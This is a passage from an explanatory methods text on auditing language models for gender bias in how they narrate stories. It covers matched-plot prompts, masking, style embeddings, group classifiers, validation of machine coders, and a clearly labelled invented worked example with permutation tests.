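| Function words and parts of speech | Software counts words like "the" and "but", or nouns and verbs | Some events need more of certain words |
| Style embeddings | An encoder learns to ignore the subject | It learns this only partly |
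| Predicting the group | A classifier guesses the group from masked text | The classifier can rely on events |
| Machine-coded features | A language model answers questions about each story | The answers may depend on events or on the character's group |

### From a shared topic to a shared plot

Lee and colleagues fixed the topic by asking for stories about a chef cooking for a loved one. Escouflaire (2026) controlled many more conditions in *CroCoSyn*, a corpus of 25,920 film synopses in English and French written by small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. The prompts varied the protagonist's gender, the genre, the period, the length and several other things, with one synopsis for every possible combination. Male, female and unspecified protagonists therefore have 8,640 synopses each, spread evenly over the genres, so a gender gap can't arise just because heroines appear in more romances.

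Differences in wording between synopses about men and women can still come from the events, because the model was free to choose what happened in each film. In the action synopses, it more often made men mercenaries and detectives, and women hackers and journalists. A film about a hacker needs different words from one about a mercenary, even if the same narrator tells both. The corpus is therefore better suited to studying bias in content than in manner.

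Matching prompts by similarity doesn't solve the problem either. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, rated 360 pairs of *StoryScope* prompts that an encoder had judged similar and found only two pairs that gave nearly equivalent instructions for a story. Payam also found that stories by different models were about 41% closer together, on 213 narrative features, when they came from the same prompt than from similar prompts.

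A matched-plot design goes further and lists the events in the prompt, changing only the group the characters belong to. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on measuring how similar stories are, includes a prompt for rewriting a short plot summary with new names and a new setting but "the same sequence of events". An auditor could use it to produce many such plots by putting each one in several settings, and then have the model tell every version about both groups.

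The outline should use neutral wording, because a model may copy a word like "bravely" into the story. It should also include what the protagonist feels. Fiction normally has no separate record of events, so in the earlier example of Ines and the harbour lamp, nobody could tell whether Ines was calm in the first telling or the narrator had left out her fear. The outline provides that record. If it includes her fear of the dark, a telling that never mentions her fear differs in manner from one that does.

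A prompt that fixes the events of a story still leaves open how the story is told. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots for fiction, describes a user who gave GPT-3.5 the characters' names and backstories and the main events, and mentioned in passing that someone buys a scarf. GPT-3.5 opened its 679-word story with the scarf. An audit could compare such choices of manner, including what a story opens with and what it dwells on, between demographic groups.

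The weakness of giving the model a list of required events is that it can still invent details between them. If a 600-word story has eight required events, the model has about 75 words for each, which is enough to add gendered details such as a shawl for a heroine or a toolbox for a hero. ChatGPT added details of this kind to the reference letters in Wan and colleagues' study. A longer list of events leaves less room for invented details, but also less for narration.

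### Removing names and other clues

Masking keeps an encoder from rating two stories as similar just because their heroes share a name. It can also hide a character's group from whoever codes the stories.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy had language models delete the names, which made similarity scores follow meaning much more closely. But they told the models to keep "he" and "she", so an audit of gender would need to change the pronouns too. Deletion also leaves broken sentences such as "quickly ran to the store", which would distort any measure based on grammar.

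Giving every protagonist the same name is simpler. In Manchanda and Shivaswamy's small test, this worked about as well as deleting the names, and every encoder scored a paraphrase above a paragraph with a different meaning at least 92% of the time. For an audit of gender, software could also change every protagonist's pronouns to "she". A coder might still have assumptions about women, but would apply them to every story.

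Topic words are harder to mask. Deleting whatever words predict the group, as Bhatt and colleagues did for nationality, could delete the bias itself. If a narrator keeps calling heroines "poor little thing", those words predict the group and would be among the first deleted. An auditor should decide in advance which kinds of words to mask, such as names, pronouns, family terms and places, and keep all other words, even those that predict the group.

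### Small words and grammar

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, has long relied on how often a text uses function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", and each part of speech. A story about a lighthouse and one about a bakery use many of the same function words, so the frequency of these words depends less on the subject than the frequency of nouns does.

Counts of small words can even reveal structure. Of the two tellings about Ines, only the second uses "had", three times, because it starts at the end and looks back. But events also affect these counts. A climb needs "up" and "over", a heroine with several companions raises the count of "they" and "we", and dialogue brings in "I" and "you". The counts are most informative when the plots match, and they reveal little about tone or point of view.

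### Embeddings that try to ignore the subject

A style embedding should place two texts close together if their writing is alike, whatever they are about. Researchers usually train one on sets of three texts. An anchor *a* has the same style as a positive example *p* and a different style from a negative example *n*. Training reduces

loss = max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*)² − *d*(*a*, *n*)² + *m*)

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a margin. Suppose the squared distances are 0.5 to the positive example and 0.3 to the negative one, and the margin is 0.1. The loss is then 0.3, so training moves *p* closer to *a* and *n* further away. Once the distances are, say, 0.2 and 0.6, the loss is zero.

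What the embedding learns depends on the examples used to train it. Earlier researchers chose a positive example by the same author on a different topic and a negative example by another author on the same topic. They used Reddit forums or conversations as a rough guide to topic. But a person may discuss the same video game in two forums, so the embedding can learn to recognise the game instead of the style.

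*StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) controlled content more directly by having GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-exact paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as formal tone, contractions and the active voice. For the active voice, the anchor might be an active sentence about a handbag, the positive example an active sentence about tropical diseases, and the negative example a passive version of the handbag sentence, so only style can identify the right match. Human annotators agreed 92% of the time about which sentence in a pair had the intended feature.

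Researchers test a style embedding for content leakage by comparing an anchor sentence with two others, one with the same style but different content and one with the same content but a different style. The embedding succeeds if it places the anchor closer to the sentence with the same style, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Embedding | Style competes with content | Content gives no help |
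|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, with no style training | 5% | 90% |
| LUAR, trained to recognise authors | 3% | 86% |
| CISR, trained on authors with a topic control | 22% | 77% |
| StyleDistance | 29% | 87% |

*Average success over five features, including formality, complexity and contractions.*

Even StyleDistance usually matched texts by content rather than style. It did well on formality (72%) but poorly on contractions (20%). The second column shows a test in which each embedding was used to match two versions of one sentence with two versions of another, so content could not affect the result. Ordinary RoBERTa did best on this test. Although these tests use short texts rather than whole stories, they strongly support using matched plots, because holding content constant seems to help more than any special training.

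A style embedding may also miss differences between demographic groups, or get their direction wrong. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao et al., 2026) studied 81 people who edited a language model's drafts to sound more like themselves. It compared how close the drafts were to the natural style of two groups: 10 non-Hispanic white participants, and 23 Hispanic or non-white participants who wanted their ethnicity to come across in their writing. Measured with the style embedding CISR, the drafts were closer to the white participants' style than to the other group's, by 1.08 standard deviations. Measured with another embedding, LUAR, they were further from it, by 0.54. Both results were statistically significant.

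The two embeddings had agreed on the main questions, which used all 81 people. Baumler and colleagues concluded that such embeddings may not be sensitive enough to measure demographic differences reliably in small samples. Their groups were writers, not fictional characters, but an auditor with a few dozen stories per group could face the same problem.

Choosing the best embedding isn't straightforward either. The researchers tested how well six embeddings could find another text by the same person among 81 candidates. LUAR ranked the right text first 45% of the time and StyleDistance 25%, although LUAR had done far worse in the leakage test. LUAR may have matched texts partly by subject, or it may be better with longer texts.

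Small habits can also have a large effect on similarity scores. One participant, who never put a space after a comma, added two sentences to a draft, and its similarity to that person's own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. After the researchers corrected the apparent typos, the score was 0.70.

An auditor should use at least two embeddings that were trained differently, and test both on planted differences. For example, software could rewrite some sentences in half the stories in the passive voice. An embedding that fails to separate the altered stories from the rest would be unlikely to detect a subtler difference between groups. StyleDistance's training examples were half single sentences and half social media posts, so it would probably be of little use for measuring flashbacks or pace.

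### Guessing the group from masked text

Another approach is to train a classifier to predict the protagonist's group from the masked stories. If it does better than chance on new stories, the groups' stories still differ after masking. This approach can find differences that nobody thought to measure, but the classifier may be using content rather than manner.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how badly this can mislead. They trained classifiers to tell English Bible translations apart, which is a question of style because the translations share their content. They varied how many passages the translations had in common during training, using the measure

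*α* = 1 − *I*(*C*; *S*) / *H*(*S*)

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and *I*(*C*; *S*) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. *α* is 1 if both translations supply the same passages, and 0 if one supplies only Genesis and the other only Exodus, because the passage then identifies the translation.

A classifier trained with *α* at 0 was right 94.9% of the time on new texts with the same split. Its accuracy fell to 55.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when both translations supplied the same passages, so it had mostly learned the subject matter. A classifier trained with *α* at 1 scored 86% to 89% in every test. Its internal representation also contained much less information about content. The researchers could use it to find the same passage in another translation less than 10% of the time, compared with over 70% for the classifier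 trained with *α* at 0.

An audit with free prompts resembles the case where *α* is 0, because the model can give each group its own events. High accuracy is then little evidence of a difference in manner. In a matched-plot design, *α* is 1 as far as the outlines go. The auditor should also train the classifier on some outlines and test it on others, so that learning which group's heroines carry a shawl in a lighthouse story doesn't help it classify a bakery story. Content that recurs in every plot, such as heroines who cry, could still help. Accuracy also doesn't show which layer of the telling differs, so a high score is best treated as a reason to look more closely.

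No published audit of stories appears to have combined group prediction with matched plots.

### Checking a machine's reading of a story

Measuring point of view, pace and framing requires interpreting each story, and an audit of thousands of stories will usually use a language model to do this. To validate the model's answers, people code a sample of the stories using the same definitions, without seeing those answers or, if possible, the character's group. The researcher then checks how well the people agree with one another and how well the model agrees with them.

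Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose 80% of stories follow the order of events, and two coders each assign that label to 80% of the stories at random. They would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders actually agreed on 80% of the stories, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or only about 0.38.

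Muthukumarana and colleagues ran this kind of check on the word counts in their bedtime stories. Three readers compared 50 matched pairs of stories and marked which one had more agency, warmth, ability or emphasis on family. The readers agreed well, scoring 0.76 to 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for several coders. The researchers then tested whether pairs with a bigger gap in word counts also had a bigger gap in the readers' eyes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is none, the results were:

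| Quality | Word counts and readers |
|---|---|
| Communion (warmth) | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.12 |
| Ability | 0.04 |

Only the result for communion was clearly above zero. The finding that stories for sons have 8.5% more agency language is therefore sound as a word count, but it is weak evidence that readers would find those stories more agentic. The sample had only fifty pairs, and the three readers had similar backgrounds, so the true match for agency could be considerably better or worse. A language model, which the paper calls "GPT Astra-6", judged the same pairs but was a poor substitute for the readers, since its kappa with them was only 0.18 to 0.36.

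To check *StoryScope*'s machine-coded features, Payam recoded 14 of them in 400 stories and compared the answers with *StoryScope*'s for half of those stories. Agreement varied widely.

| Feature | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| First, second or third person | 85.5% |
| One clear climax | 79.5% |
| How much the story jumps in time | 62.0% |
| How many characters' perspectives the reader gets | 50.5% |
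| Main technique for showing inner life | 35.0% |
| Whether the protagonist initiates or reacts | 28.5% |
| Which types of relationship appear | 2.5% |

The lowest figure understates agreement, because coders could choose several types of relationship and every choice had to match. On average, the two codings shared about 40% of the types that appeared in either one. But agreement was also low for inner life and initiative, which matter most to an audit of framing and point of view.

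The differences affected Payam's main result. With *StoryScope*'s answers, stories by different models were 38% closer when they shared a prompt than when they came from similar prompts. With the recoded answers, the figure was 19%. One person did the recoding by reviewing labels that an AI had suggested, so it is not a perfect standard. Payam claims only that the size of an effect can depend heavily on who codes the stories, not that the recoding is more accurate.

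The stories also looked more alike when judged by *StoryScope*'s answers. It often recorded a "mixed" protagonist where Payam recorded one who mostly took the initiative. If a coder falls back on a middle answer when a story is hard to judge, the stories will seem more uniform than they are. If the coder does this more often for one group, the audit will find homogeneity bias that isn't there.

*Show, Don't Tell* (Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a character's group can affect such judgments. It introduces LIIPA, a set of prompts that have a language model rate characters' intellect, appearance and power as low, neutral or high. The researchers tested LIIPA on 2,000 generated stories that revealed these qualities only through actions and gave no demographic details. Then they had a model insert an identity for the characters. The accuracy of the power ratings fell by about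 6% when a character became a woman, but did not fall when a character became a man. Across all identities and qualities, the most common new error was rating a "low" character as "neutral".

A coder who overlooks powerlessness more often in heroines than in heroes could hide a bias. Suppose 100 heroines and 100 heroes are powerless, and the coder recognises 80 of the heroes but only 70 of the heroines. The heroines would seem powerless less often, although the stories treated both groups alike. If the stories had made more heroines than heroes powerless, the error would hide part of the difference.

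Jaipersaud and colleagues also found that asking the model directly for a rating was most accurate. But the accuracy of this method varied more between groups than when the model first listed words describing the character and then rated the list. The models are now old, and inserting an identity may have changed the stories in other ways. Still, an auditor should have the coder read masked stories and should report its agreement with people separately for each group.

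### A worked example

This audit is invented, and so are all its numbers. It asks whether a model narrates stories about women and men differently.

The auditor prepares 20 outlines of eight events each. Ten come from stories the model wrote about women in response to open-ended prompts, and ten from its stories about men. Each outline includes the protagonist's feelings. From each outline, the model writes 50 stories about a woman and 50 about a man, for a total of 2,000. Each story is about 600 words long and can present the events in any order.

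A language model checks each story for the eight events and notes any important additions, and two people check a sample. The check is passed by 935 stories about women and 945 about men, so the failure rates are 6.5% and 5.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. If many more stories about women had failed because the audited model had an uncle climb the lighthouse stairs in the woman's place, dropping those stories without reporting them would have hidden a bias. The auditor therefore reports the failures as a result about content.

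**Masking.** Software gives every protagonist the same name and pronoun, and standardises the other characters' names.

Many encoders give longer texts higher similarity scores, so the auditor divides the stories into those above and below 600 words and compares only stories in the same band. The groups' averages can still differ because 60% of the stories about women are long, compared with 40% of those about men. If two long stories always scored 0.76 and two short ones 0.70, regardless of group, the overall average would be 0.742 for women and 0.718 for men, because a larger share of the women's pairs would be long. Giving the two bands equal weight brings both averages to 0.730.

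The difference in length is also a finding in itself. When the events are the same, more words mean a slower telling.

To find average differences between demographic groups, the auditor measures how much of each story describes the protagonist's thoughts and feelings, and whether the story tells events out of order. To measure variety, the auditor uses style embeddings to compare pairs of stories written from the same outline.

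**Shuffling the labels.** Software then shuffles the labels "woman" and "man" among the stories for each outline, keeping the number of each the same, and recalculates every gap. It repeats this 2,000 times to show how large a gap chance alone would produce. Each story moves as a whole and takes all its pairs with it, so overlapping pairs don't exaggerate the certainty. Shuffling within outlines keeps differences between plots out of the comparison. Muthukumarana and colleagues tested their word counts in the same way, shuffling "son" and "daughter" among stories with the same model, country and storyteller. If *k* of *B* shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, then

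*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*)

so if none of the 2,000 does, *p* is about 0.0005.

| Measure | Women | Men | Gap | Middle 95% of shuffled gaps | Outlines where women score higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about thoughts or feelings | 31% | 26% | 5 points | −1.1 to 1.1 | 17 of 20 |
| Stories told out of order | 12% | 13% | −1 point | −3 to 3 | 9 of 20 |
| Style similarity of two tellings | 0.741 | 0.730 | 0.011 | −0.006 to 0.006 | 13 of 20 |

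*Invented results.*

The model gives more space to women's inner lives than to men's in 17 of the 20 plots. If each plot were a coin toss, women would score higher in 17 or more only about 0.1% of the time. There is no sign that the model tells women's stories out of order more or less often than men's.

The similarity result is harder to interpret. The gap is larger than chance would produce in these 20 outlines, so the label made some difference. But women's stories score higher in only 13 of them, and 20 coin tosses would give at least 13 heads about 13% of the time. A few outlines may account for most of the gap. The auditor would need more outlines, not more tellings of these 20, to find out whether the model tells women's stories more uniformly in general.

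### What a fixed plot leaves out

A model may show bias mainly through its choice of plot. If it rarely sends a heroine out into a storm, an audit that requires her to go will miss this, however carefully the auditor compares the telling. The audit will also test stories that the model would seldom write without being told the plot. Requiring all eight events prevents the model from leaving any out, though choosing what to leave out is part of manner. An auditor could reduce this last problem by making some events optional and counting how often the model omits them for each group.

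These are good reasons not to rely on matched plots alone, but free and matched prompts measure different things. Free prompts show how the stories differ when a user asks only for a story about a woman or a man, while matched prompts show whether the telling still differs when the events are the same. Matched prompts also reflect some real use, since *AI Fiction in the Wild* found that some users supply the plot and leave the prose to the model.

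Running both also helps to show where a difference comes from. In the invented audit, half the outlines came from the model's own stories about women and half from its stories about men, so the result for thoughts and feelings can be split up:

| Source of the outline | Told about a woman | Told about a man |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stories about women | 34% | 30% |
| The model's stories about men | 28% | 22% |

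*Invented percentages of sentences about the protagonist's thoughts or feelings.*

Suppose free prompts give figures of 34% for women and 22% for men, a gap of 12 points. Changing only the protagonist makes a difference of 4 points in one set of plots and 6 in the other, an average of 5. Changing only the plots makes a difference of 6 points for women and 8 for men, an average of 7, so more than half of the gap comes from what happens in the stories. This split is approximate, because the effect of the protagonist depends somewhat on the plot and 20 outlines can't represent everything the model might write. An auditor who used only free prompts could easily have attributed all 12 points to point of view, and one who used only matched prompts would have missed the 7 points that come from the choice of plot.
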